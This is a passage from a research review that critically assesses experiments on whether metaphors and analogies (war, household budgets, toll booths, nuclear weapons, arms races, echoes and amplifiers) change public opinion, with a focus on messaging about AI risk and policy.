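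n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 5 percent threshold corresponds to 1.96 standard errors and the 80 percent chance to another 0.84. Squaring their sum gives the 7.85.

For a rise from 50 to 55 percent, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.4975 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each group needs about 1,560 people. For a rise from 50 to 52 percent, each group needs about 9,800. Because the difference is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

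Researchers can use smaller samples if they ask how strongly people support a policy instead of asking yes or no. The number of people needed per group is then n = 15.7 / d², where d is the effect size. A 5-point difference near an even split is a d of about 0.126, which requires about 1,000 people per group. The average effect of metaphorical concepts (0.22) requires about 320, and that of metaphorical words (0.04) about 9,800.

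The 91 studies in Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis had 382 participants on average. With two equal groups, a study of that size can reliably detect a d of about 0.29 or more, but it has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the average effect of 0.11. Most experiments on an ordinary political metaphor would therefore find no significant effect even if the metaphor worked. Those that did find one would tend to overestimate it, because in a study this small an effect has to reach about 0.20, nearly twice the average, to be significant.

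## Whether explicit analogies persuade

Most research on metaphor has tested implicit comparisons. In the crime experiments, for example, few readers thought the word "beast" or "virus" had influenced them. Warnings about AI usually make the comparison openly, as Hendrycks did with nuclear war. Readers then know that the writer is trying to persuade them, and may respond differently.

An open comparison could be weaker because readers notice it. Annette Markham, a professor of information studies quoted in the Benton Institute's *Cloud? Mall?*, argues that the most powerful metaphors are the ones people don't notice, though this is her opinion, not an experimental result. An open comparison could also be stronger, because the writer can say which similarities matter and what follows from them instead of leaving readers to work it out. The crime research barely tests this, since even the simile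 in the German replication ("crime is like a virus") comes without an argument.

### Comparisons with past wars

Politicians often justify a foreign policy by comparing a crisis with an earlier one. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American supporters of the war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents warned of another Vietnam.

A decade earlier, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich had found that such comparisons can influence people even when they have no bearing on the decision. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis. The description contained irrelevant similarities to the Second World War or to Vietnam, and these influenced the students' recommendations. In two related studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players more highly when the description included an irrelevant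 comparison with a professional in the same position.

These samples are tiny. Even if the 42 students were split into only two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about d = 0.9 or larger, so if the true effect is smaller, the experiment probably overestimates it. The study also hinted at the similarities instead of arguing for them, which makes it more like the crime experiments than a speech comparing Saddam with Hitler.

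In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) studied how people work through an explicit analogy. In the two days after the Gulf War began, they asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler, whether or not they agreed, and to match the other leaders and countries to those of the Second World War. Students could match the United States to itself under Franklin Roosevelt, or to Britain, which had opposed Hitler earlier under Churchill.

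Of the 42 students who gave Spellman and Holyoak a usable set of matches, 34 (81 percent) matched Bush and America to a leader and that leader's country. For example, students who matched Bush to Churchill also matched America to Britain. This fits the idea that people map a whole system of relations rather than one item at a time.

In a second experiment, 76 other students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but emphasising different people and countries. Of the 50 students in the analysis, 88 percent matched Bush and the United States to a leader and his own country, even though two of the histories encouraged them not to. The histories did affect which pair they chose. Nearly all the students who gave consistent answers cast Bush as Roosevelt after reading a history that emphasised Roosevelt and America, and as Churchill after reading one that emphasised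 Churchill and Britain.

A speaker can therefore influence what people take from an analogy by choosing which facts to mention about the thing AI is compared to. This probably applies to the nuclear weapons analogy too, since a history of inspections and a history of the Manhattan Project suggest different roles for governments and AI companies.

Many of the students also knew too little to use the analogy. In the first experiment, 41 of the 122 gave no match for Bush, America or both, and 15 didn't match Iraq to Germany, although the researchers had told them to assume Saddam was Hitler. The 81 percent comes from the third who knew the most or tried the hardest.

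Spellman and Holyoak wrote that it was hardly an exaggeration to say that the United States "went to war over an analogy". They reported how students matched the two wars, but not whether doing so made anyone more willing to fight, so their experiments don't support this claim.

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) measured persuasion in three preregistered experiments with 4,444 Americans, using invented crises set in 2030. In one crisis, China invades Taiwan and the American president decides on a strong military response. Some participants read only about the decision. Others also read the president's justification, which recalled the Munich Agreement of 1938, when giving in to Hitler's demands led to further conquests. Other crises involved a Chinese military base in Panama, which the president compared to the Cuban Missile Crisis, and mass killings in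 Myanmar, which he compared to the Bosnian War.

On average, the analogies raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. When opinion is split almost evenly, that corresponds to an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 0.19. The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans in nearly all the tests.

However, the comparison group in these results read no justification, so any sensible reason might have made the president's decision look better. The third experiment, with 1,469 people, addressed this by adding two other justifications for defending Taiwan. In one, the president relied on his gut feeling, and in the other, on experts from the Defense and State Departments. In both, he reached the same conclusion as with the Munich analogy, that letting China take Taiwan would encourage further conquests, so these versions come close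 to a literal control.

The analogy did better than gut feeling (p = 0.034) but did not differ detectably from the experts' advice (p = 0.413). With four groups of about 370 people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than d = 0.2. Still, a large part of the 7.4 points may come from offering any good reason, so a campaigner can't assume that a nuclear comparison will do better than an expert's warning.

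The analogies had their largest effect on opinions of the president. They raised the share of participants who credited him with qualities such as competence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points, and the share who believed the policy would succeed by 7.8 points. Some participants may have admired a president who knew some history without applying any lesson from 1938 to the policy.

Two analogies had no significant effect. In a scenario about a nuclear crisis with Iran, the president ordered a limited strike and cited either the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War to explain why he wouldn't try to overthrow the government. Blair and colleagues suggest that these analogies failed because they argued against an alternative rather than directly for the strike. They also expected analogies to past failures to be more persuasive than analogies to past successes, but found no evidence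 of a difference when they described the Bosnian intervention as a failure to some participants and as a success to others. This is relevant to AI because many AI analogies are to disasters.

### The household budget

Many politicians say that a government, like a household, can't keep spending more than it earns. The analogy implies austerity, meaning spending cuts or tax rises to reduce the deficit. A common explanation is that voters accept austerity because they understand government borrowing through this analogy.

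Barnes and Hicks (2022), in *Are Policy Analogies Persuasive?*, chose the analogy between government and household budgets as a "most likely case", one in which an analogy should affect policy preferences if any analogy does. Government deficits are abstract, while nearly everyone knows what it is like to run short of money at home. It is also easy to conclude that a government in debt should cut back, since a household in debt has to. If this analogy fails, there is less reason to expect one with a less familiar source to work.

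Barnes and Hicks used their own survey data from the United Kingdom to examine the relationship between accepting the analogy and supporting austerity, and they also tested the analogy experimentally. They found no evidence in either analysis that the analogy changed people's preferences about the government's budget. They concluded that people who support austerity endorse the analogy to justify a view they already hold.

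The experiment may have come too late to detect an effect. British politicians had made the household comparison for years, so it may already have persuaded everyone it could, in which case reading it again would add nothing. The result is therefore stronger evidence that repeating a familiar analogy doesn't persuade people now than that the analogy never worked. The nuclear comparison for AI is becoming familiar too. A null result for one analogy also can't rule out an effect as small as the average for political metaphors.

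An American study, *Metaphorical Accounting*, found that the household comparison can still influence a different judgement. In its first experiment, everyone received the same information about the federal budget, but some read that it was similar to a household's budget and others that it was different. Those who read that the two were similar considered a presidential candidate's personal finances more relevant. This follows from the analogy, because if running a country's budget is like running a household's, someone who manages money badly at home may be a poor choice for president. Most people have probably thought less about whether a candidate's finances matter than about whether governments should cut spending, so they may have had a weaker opinion to defend.

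### Toll booths on the internet

A comparison did appear to change policy preferences in a debate over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data equally. In 2008, providers wanted to charge companies extra for faster delivery, and supporters of net neutrality wanted Congress to stop them.

*Toll Booths on the Information Superhighway?* (Hartman, 2012) gave participants an article that ended with a quotation from a congressman who supported the law. In one version, he said the providers wanted to "set up toll booths on the Internet", leaving some companies in an express lane and the rest waiting in line. In the literal version, he said they wanted to charge fees, leaving some companies with fast services and the rest with slower connections. The toll booths are still a metaphor rather than an explicit analogy, because the congressman didn't argue that the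 internet is like a road. But readers could see that he was using the metaphor to promote a law, so its persuasive purpose was more obvious than that of the beast or virus metaphors.

In the first experiment, with 131 students, the toll booth metaphor made no difference overall. It raised support by 21 percent of the scale among students who knew the least about politics and lowered it by 12 percent among those who knew the most, though the drop was only marginally significant. Hartman suggests that knowledgeable students may have recognised the metaphor as an attempt to persuade them and resisted it, or found that it didn't fit how they already thought about the issue.

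The second experiment had 141 adults and added a third group, which read only the background. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicted support was 0.61 after the toll booth version, 0.47 after the literal version and 0.44 after the background alone. Hartman describes the metaphor's advantage as 30 to 40 percent, but that is relative to the other groups' scores. The difference from the literal version is 14 percent of the scale. This time, people's political knowledge made no significant difference.

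The gap between the metaphor and the literal version converts to a d of about 0.48, but the confidence interval is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.9. The participants were also a convenience sample, mostly Californians whom research assistants recruited through their contacts. Roughly combining the two experiments gives a d of about 0.20, which could still be zero, since the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.47. This estimate is close to the average for metaphorical concepts in the meta-analysis by Brugman and colleagues.

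If the toll booth analogy did work where the household budget analogy failed, one possible reason is that people knew much less about net neutrality than about government deficits. In a 2006 national survey, only 7 percent of American adults had heard or seen anything about net neutrality, and 88 percent of Hartman's students had never heard of it. Voters have heard about deficits for years.

Most people also had no opinion on net neutrality, so the metaphor didn't have to change one. Hartman cites a 1991 Dutch experiment on an extreme political party, in which metaphors were no more persuasive than literal statements and perhaps slightly less. He thinks the participants already had strong views about the party. The president's decisions in Blair and colleagues' experiments were about hypothetical crises, so participants had no settled opinion about those either, although they may well have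 had one about China.

The analogies also differed in how well they fit their subjects. A toll booth charges people for passage, which is almost exactly what the providers wanted to do, and people already called the internet an information superhighway. The household comparison is easier to dispute, because governments can raise taxes and many can issue their own currency. In Blair and colleagues' experiments, analogies that directly supported the president's decision worked better than those that didn't.

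These explanations are plausible, but comparing these studies hasn't isolated any of them, because the studies also differed in country, outcome and sample. If the explanations are right, an AI analogy should be most persuasive when it supports a specific proposal that few people have heard of, such as a system for tracking advanced chips modelled on the way inspectors account for uranium. It should be less persuasive on the general question of whether governments should regulate AI, because more people have already made up their minds about that.

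### When the opinion comes before the analogy

Barnes and Hicks concluded that people accept the analogy because they already hold the opinion. This reverse causation may also explain why people who distrust AI liken it to a thief. Researchers can easily mistake it for persuasion when they rely on a survey.

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether AI is like nuclear technology and whether they support licences for AI developers. These figures are invented:

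| | Support licences | Oppose licences | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the comparison | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Reject the comparison | 200 | 300 | 40% |

Support for licences is 40 points higher among people who accept the comparison. A campaigner might conclude that overall support would rise from 60 to 80 percent if everyone accepted it.

But now suppose that 600 of these people already supported licences because they distrust large technology companies, and the other 400 already opposed licences. When the researcher asks about nuclear technology, two-thirds of the supporters (400 people) accept the comparison because it helps their case, and a quarter of the opponents (100 people) accept it too. This produces the same table, but promoting the comparison would win the campaign no more support.

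Random assignment can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 500 of another 1,000 people to read the comparison, the other 500 don't read it, and 300 in each group support licences. The comparison then had no effect on average. The 40-point gap could still appear if the researcher asked everyone afterwards whether they accepted the comparison.

A second experiment could test whether influence also runs in the opposite direction, from people's opinion of the policy to their opinion of the analogy. The researcher could give half the participants a reason to support licences that has nothing to do with nuclear technology, and then ask everyone whether the comparison is a good one. If the first half accepted it more often, the answer would be yes. Influence can run in both directions at once, so evidence for one doesn't exclude the other.

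Reverse causation can also affect part of an experiment. Hartman asked participants how clear and convincing they found the congressman's argument, and calculated that these ratings accounted for 76 percent of the metaphor's effect on support for net neutrality. But he had randomly assigned only the text, not the ratings, so some people may have found the argument convincing because they had come to like the policy.

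The history of the Gulf War can be read in the same two ways. Americans who accepted the comparison with Hitler may have supported the war because of it, or they may have accepted it because they already wanted to fight. Opponents compared the war to Vietnam, which fits either explanation.

An analogy could strengthen the views of people who already lean towards a policy, even if it persuades no one else. Blair and colleagues cite research in Chile that compared police brutality with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet. The comparison increased support for police reform, but only among people already inclined to favour it, such as those on the left. The analogy did change some people's answers, so this differs from reverse causation. Such an analogy could help a campaign that needs its supporters to care more, but it would also widen the gap between them and everyone else.

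## Experiments on metaphors and comparisons for AI

Most experiments on metaphor and analogy are about crime, war, cancer or government budgets. Researchers have also varied how they describe AI, but few have changed only the metaphor or analogy. A text that presents AI as a Pandora's box also includes a warning of disaster, and a text about an arms race also includes information about what China is doing. If such a text changes people's views, the comparison may have contributed little to the change.

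### Human-like language

People often describe AI with words that normally apply to humans, such as "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Critics worry that these metaphors lead people to overestimate what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by rewriting articles about AI with and without such words.

The researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Others read about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Each text came in two versions. For example, one version of the language model text said that nobody fully understands how the models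 "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Because the second version is a literal control, this experiment isolates the effect of its metaphor better than the other studies of AI do.

Hou and colleagues used 13 measures, covering who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. None was about policy. They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the data would be ten times as likely with the effect as without it. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence of no effect.

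When the researchers combined the results for the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will match human teachers. Human-like wording seemed to change answers to that question among people who read about language models, but the evidence was weak. One such result among 26 comparisons (13 measures for each of the two subjects) could easily be due to chance.

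About 360 people read each style of writing, enough to reliably detect a difference of about d = 0.21. The average effect of metaphorical words in Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis was 0.04, so these results are as compatible with a tiny effect as with no effect.

This null result could mean that the wording doesn't matter, that people don't change their minds about AI in one sitting, or that the questions were too crude to detect a change. To check, Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. After reading them, people thought AI was much worse for society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and were less confident in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). The survey could therefore detect changes in some answers after one sitting, which makes it more likely that human-like wording has little immediate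 effect.

The evidence from the fifth group also has weaknesses. Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers before and after reading, but not with another group's. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, so some of the change in those answers may come from the questions. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times. The result was inconclusive for the question of whether humans could lose control of AI, a possibility central to many warnings about catastrophe.

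One of the articles about danger also said that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". No group read the same articles without this comparison, so the experiment can't show whether it had an effect. The contrast does suggest that what a text says about AI matters more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

People who had read about the dangers also described a conversation with a chatbot in slightly more human-like terms. The evidence is weak (a Bayes factor of 2.7), but it suggests that changing people's beliefs about AI can change the metaphors they use. This could partly explain why people in Cheng and colleagues' survey who likened AI to a thief tended to trust it less.

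### Echoes and amplifiers

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a larger set of tests, with 7,867 American adults in three survey waves. The institute, a non-profit think tank, wanted to help advocates explain how AI can reproduce society's biases, for example when police use old arrest records to decide where to send patrols.

The researchers started with seven comparisons, including steroids, a telescope, a rigged game and a saw that cuts a groove, and tried them out in 50 short interviews. The surveys then tested 32 messages, nine of which used one of four metaphors:

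- Amplifying. AI amplifies the biases already in society.
- Echoing. AI results echo those biases, and the harm "reverberates".
- Shredding. AI breaks data into shreds and tapes them back together, which distorts the original.
- Data mining. AI extracts value from data that would otherwise lie untapped.

Participants read one message for at least 30 seconds and then rated their agreement with a series of statements. The control group read nothing. FrameWorks says the surveys ran between July 2022 and March 2023, but it also says it refined messages for the surveys in focus groups in August 2023, so at least one of these dates is probably wrong.

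FrameWorks recommends the echo and amplification metaphors and charts their effects, but it doesn't chart the effects of the shredding or data mining metaphors. It labels the differences as percentages, although the scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Message | Belief | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 |
| Echo, with a passage on power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 |
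| Amplification | AI is unbiased | −3.99 |
| Amplification | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 |

The echo metaphor had a statistically significant effect only when the message also said that powerful people have a lot of control over society and that AI echoes their interests. This suggests the passage on power had a larger effect than the metaphor. The first effect of amplification was statistically significant, but the second was only marginally significant.

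Because the control group saw no message, these figures can't show what either metaphor added. The echo messages also defined AI, said that it has no awareness, and explained that humans choose its data and test its results. Any of this could have changed people's answers. Messages without any of the four metaphors had effects of about the same size. One message explaining how biased data lead to biased results raised a measure of belief in harm by 7.24. Two messages explaining the human work behind AI lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.42 and 6.23.

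The third wave included an echo message and an amplification message that both had the passage on power and were almost identical apart from the metaphor. Comparing them directly, much as Thibodeau and Boroditsky compared "beast" with "virus", would show whether the choice of metaphor mattered, but FrameWorks compared each message only with the control group.

The groups were also small. The third wave divided 3,379 people among 14 messages and a control, or about 225 per group, which is enough to reliably detect an effect of roughly d = 0.26. FrameWorks doesn't publish the standard deviations, but if they were about 20 points, d was about 0.33 for the echo message with the passage on power and about 0.09 for the plain echo message. The confidence interval for the plain version would run from about −0.10 to 0.27, so it may still have a modest effect.

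Small groups are a bigger problem when researchers make many comparisons. The third wave tested 14 messages on around ten outcomes, which allowed about 140 comparisons with the control group. Even if no message worked, roughly seven of these would reach the usual 5 percent significance threshold by chance. FrameWorks doesn't describe any correction for this, and it charts only the results that support its recommendations.

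In the second wave, participants rated ten policy proposals, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI harms them and setting up a federal commission to regulate AI. But the published effects of the metaphors don't include any on support for policies, which is the most important gap for campaigners. In the interviews, people who heard the amplification metaphor suggested more regulation, training for programmers and media literacy lessons for users, but there was no comparison group.

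The FrameWorks Institute's advice may work against a campaign about losing control of AI. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't aware or conscious in the way humans are. In the focus groups and interviews, this definition seemed to reassure people who had said AI could one day take over. FrameWorks counts this as a success because the definition directs attention to biases that people can do something about. But an AI system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, so the definition may reassure people about a danger it doesn't address.

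Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that warnings of extinction didn't make people less concerned about present harms. The FrameWorks results raise the possibility that some ways of explaining present harms make people talk less about extinction. This evidence is much weaker because it comes from conversations with small groups of people, and because people can talk less about a danger without worrying less about it.

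### Pandora's box

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) compared a "Pandora's box" frame with a "social progress" frame in a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. The experiment took place in March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

Everyone first read a definition of AI. One group then read that, according to some people, AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Another read that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third group read both statements, and a control group read only the definition. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reversed the scores for the question about a ban and averaged the three answers into a single score from 0 to 4.

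The text never mentioned Pandora or a box. Researchers who study science news use "Pandora's box" as a label for coverage that presents a technology as out of control and likely to end in disaster, and Bingaman and colleagues used the label in the same way. Their experiment therefore tests a one-sentence warning, not the metaphor. (The definition did contain a metaphor, since it mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves", but every group read it.)

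Average support was 2.41 after the warning, 2.50 in the control group and 2.59 after the sentence on social progress. The difference between the two frames was statistically significant, with a reported d of 0.17, or about 7 percentage points near an even split. Neither frame differed significantly from the control. As with the beast and the virus, the two opposed frames differed more from each other than either did from the control.

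The averages suggest that each sentence moved support by about d = 0.10, in opposite directions. With about 480 people in each group and a correction for comparing several pairs of groups, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 or larger. A single sentence could plausibly have an effect of 0.10, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning failed.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to see images of an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, friendly-looking robots, or villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or to see no image. The film images are closer to a comparison than the text is, because they prompt people to think of AI as a familiar monster. The images had no clear effect on support for AI by themselves, but the effect of the text depended on the image (p = 0.01). Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the warning and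 saw the film villains, and highest (2.70) among those who read about social progress and saw the smart speaker and logo.

That gap of 0.48 is almost three times the gap between the two texts, but it overstates the effect of the images. It is the difference between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Even if neither the texts nor the images had any effect, this difference would average about 0.3. A new experiment testing only these two combinations would give a fairer estimate.

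### The arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, which GovAI (2019), the Center for the Governance of AI, published the following January. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. The control group read nothing more. According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, which gives the full wording, the other three groups each read one of these messages:

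- Nationalism. Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo likens China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- War risks. The race could lead both countries to use military AI that they can't fully understand or control. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.
- Common humanity. The same warning about military AI, but with Stephen Hawking in place of Musk. Hawking warns that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also says that researchers can create AI for the good of the world.

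Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One said that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other said that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. These are the averages from the published answers, leaving out people who answered "don't know":

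| Message | Invest in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Nationalism | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| War risks | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that two of the three messages did little, but they reported that the third, about war risks, reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". This is a relative fall in an average that was already close to the middle of the scale, not a fall of 27 percentage points. The averages above give a similar figure, 31 percent, and the difference probably comes from how the researchers treated missing answers. The average fell by 0.19 on a scale that spans 4 points, a d of about 0.16. The share of people who agreed with the investment fell only from 49 to 46 percent, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent.

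The confidence interval for that d is about 0.03 to 0.30. The experiment made six comparisons with the control group, one for each pairing of message and statement. The result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment needs repeating.

The contrast with the common humanity message is also puzzling. Both messages had the same paragraph about uncontrollable military AI, so if that paragraph had turned people against military investment, both messages should have had that effect. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's optimism may have offset the warning. Participants may also have reacted differently to the two men.

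The memo in the nationalism message is an explicit nuclear analogy in favour of racing. It didn't make people more willing to invest in military AI. Average support was slightly lower than in the control group, but the difference is well within what chance could produce. The control group had also just read about an arms race with China, however, which may have left little room for the analogy to raise support further.

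Because the groups shared an introduction, the experiment also can't show how the words "arms race" affected their answers. Testing this would require another group to read the same facts about American and Chinese spending, with a phrase such as "growing investment" in place of "arms race". Separate questions about investment and cooperation would also be worth keeping, because a message can reduce support for a military build-up without persuading anyone to cooperate. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people who wanted to keep up with China were hardly less likely to want cooperation.

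Readers might also react differently now to a warning that China is catching up, because many already believe it. In 2018, 46 percent of Americans rated American AI research as above average or the best in the world, and 53 percent of a separate group said the same of Chinese research. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that by July 2026, Americans were three times as likely to say that China was ahead as to say that the United States was. It also found that 43 percent thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

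### War metaphors and support for a race

Daniel Stone, who studies political language, thinks AI safety advocates may be helping the companies they criticise. For his 2024 Cambridge talk, *International AI Narratives Research*, he analysed about 300,000 words on AI from politicians, officials, companies, academics, advocates and members of the public in Britain, the United States and the European Union. People from the industry consistently described AI as a race. Advocates and academics used many metaphors, and war was among the most common.

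Stone argues that war metaphors help the industry in three steps. First, they convince people that the stakes are high. Second, a war needs an enemy, but advocates don't agree on one. Most people distrust technology companies but don't see them as evil enough to be the enemy, so they settle on a foreign power, such as China. Third, if the enemy is China, it seems sensible for the country to support its own companies in the race.

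Stone's text analysis doesn't test this hypothesis, because it shows which metaphors each group used, not whether hearing one changed anyone's mind. His evidence about the public comes from social media comments on the political proceedings he studied, and the people who write these may have unusually strong opinions. He lists war, myth, machines and transactions as the most common metaphors in the comments. If war metaphors were leading people to think of AI as a race, we might expect race metaphors to be on that list too.

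Stone also supports his argument with Thibodeau and Boroditsky's crime experiments, but he makes the reports used in them sound more metaphorical than they were. He describes them as full of phrases about prowling criminals and vaccinating young people against crime. The original reports contained only a few metaphorical words, and later versions differed by just one word. He doesn't mention the experiments in which "beast" and "virus" had no detectable effect.

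The closest experimental evidence suggests the opposite. Zhang and Dafoe's participants all read that China was a rival, and those who also read about the danger of war were less willing to invest in military AI. However, that message warned of a real war between countries, while Stone is discussing metaphors, such as a "battleground of data privacy", which may work differently. A direct test would describe AI risks in war metaphors to one group and in plain words to another, without mentioning any country. Researchers could then ask both groups who is to blame for the risks and whether their own country should try to develop AI faster than its rivals.

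*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) draws on five focus groups and a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults in Britain. When people described AI in their own words, they tended to mention brains, machines, monsters and fakes. Politicians and other elites preferred metaphors of journeys, races and war. The journey was the most common elite metaphor but accounted for only 2.3 percent of how the public talked about AI. Stone concludes that persuasion starting from politicians' metaphors never reaches the public.

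People can respond to a metaphor they would never use themselves, so that conclusion doesn't follow from the difference in vocabulary. Few people would describe crime as a virus, for example, but the metaphor may still influence them when they read it. Sopory and Dillard's meta-analysis suggests that an unfamiliar metaphor might even work better.

Stone also dial-tested five policy messages for persuasiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring messages named someone responsible, a concrete consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages without these features did well at first, but people rated them much lower on reflection. This difference between immediate and considered reactions is useful to know when writing scripts. But dial tests don't show whether messages change anyone's view of a policy. The messages also differed in subject, so naming someone responsible may not be why some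 scored higher.

The report also covers A/B tests of how messages affect people's policy priorities. Such a test can isolate a metaphor's effect only if the researcher randomly assigns people to versions that are identical except for the metaphor.

Similarly, in the FrameWorks results, the echo metaphor did better when the message also described who has power. Neither study properly isolates this feature, but both suggest that advocates may gain more from saying who is responsible for a harm than from finding a better metaphor for it.

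### Agreement with the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, at least in how much priority it deserves. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement in an earlier survey and 26 percent disagreed. The research organisation then asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time 31 percent disagreed, and Rethink Priorities sorted their reasons into themes:

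| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |

Many who ranked other problems higher objected to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others thought pandemics were more realistic or climate change was more urgent.

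The survey can't show whether the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war put people off, because everyone read a sentence that included it. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent than AI might have disagreed with any statement that called AI a global priority. The comparison may also have won over some of the 59 percent who agreed, by making clear how serious the signatories thought the danger was.

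People can also reject the comparison because they think AI is less dangerous than nuclear war, yet still want governments to regulate AI strictly. Rethink Priorities makes the same point, and says that comparisons with other threats might provoke a backlash but that these answers don't show that they do. Some people take the sentence to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, while others take it to mean only that AI belongs on the same list of serious problems.

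Researchers could test this by showing half the participants the full statement and the other half a version that ends after "global priority". They would then need to ask both groups the same questions, such as how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and whether they support a licence requirement for AI developers. Comparing how many people agree with each version would not be enough, because the two versions make different claims. Someone could reject the longer one only because it mentions nuclear war.

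### A side-by-side test of comparisons

None of these studies randomly assigned people to read comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or tobacco and then asked them all about the same policies. A campaign therefore can't use the results to choose among the four. The results also provide little evidence of how large the differences might be, because the closest studies tested warnings, single words or messages that changed several things at once.

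A good test would have to allow for the different policies that each comparison suggests:

| AI is like | What the comparison emphasises | Policies it might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Catastrophe and rivalry between states | Inspections, treaties or a race to build first |
| Pandemics | Rapid spread and the need to prepare | Monitoring, incident reports and emergency plans |
| Climate change | Shared damage that builds up over time | International limits or a tax on the activity |
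| Tobacco | Companies that profit from harm and hide it | Lawsuits, warning labels and advertising limits |

A survey that asked only about "more regulation" could miss these differences, so it would be better to ask everyone about all these policies, including the race to build first.

The texts would also have to describe the same harm. Otherwise the study would be comparing harms again, as the tests of jobs, children and extinction did. One solution is to give everyone the same paragraph about how people could lose control of AI. The four groups given a comparison would then read one more sentence, for example that governments should take the danger as seriously as they should have taken tobacco. A control group would instead read a literal sentence saying that governments should take the danger very seriously.

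If each comparison had the average effect that Brugman and colleagues found for political metaphors (d = 0.11), the study would need about 1,300 people in each of the five groups, or 6,500 in total. FrameWorks surveyed more people than this but divided them among 32 messages and three control groups. Detecting differences between the four comparisons would take more people, because those differences could be smaller than the effect of any one comparison.

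## How long the effects last

Even a good side-by-side test of AI comparisons would probably measure opinion only minutes after participants finish reading, as most metaphor experiments do. A campaign needs the effect to last until people vote or write to a representative, which may be months later.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people read a metaphor such as "crime is a virus" and answered the same policy questions again weeks later. Thibodeau and Boroditsky questioned their participants in one sitting, and so did Hou and colleagues in their experiment on human-like language for AI. Brugman and colleagues used only the first round of answers from each study in their meta-analysis, so their averages measure only immediate effects.

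The best available evidence is therefore about political frames in general. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) pointed out that most framing research also covers a single moment, although policy debates last months or years. But some researchers have tested their participants again later.

### When researchers asked again

In 2011, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese tested a news frame that emphasised the economic benefits of letting Bulgaria and Romania into the European Union. It raised support by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was 0.93 points a day later, 1.35 after a week and 0.81, about three-quarters of its original size, after two weeks. The rise after a week is probably due to chance. The effect lasted longest among people who knew a moderate amount about politics. People who know little may lack the background to connect the frame to anything, while people who know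 a lot may already have firm opinions.

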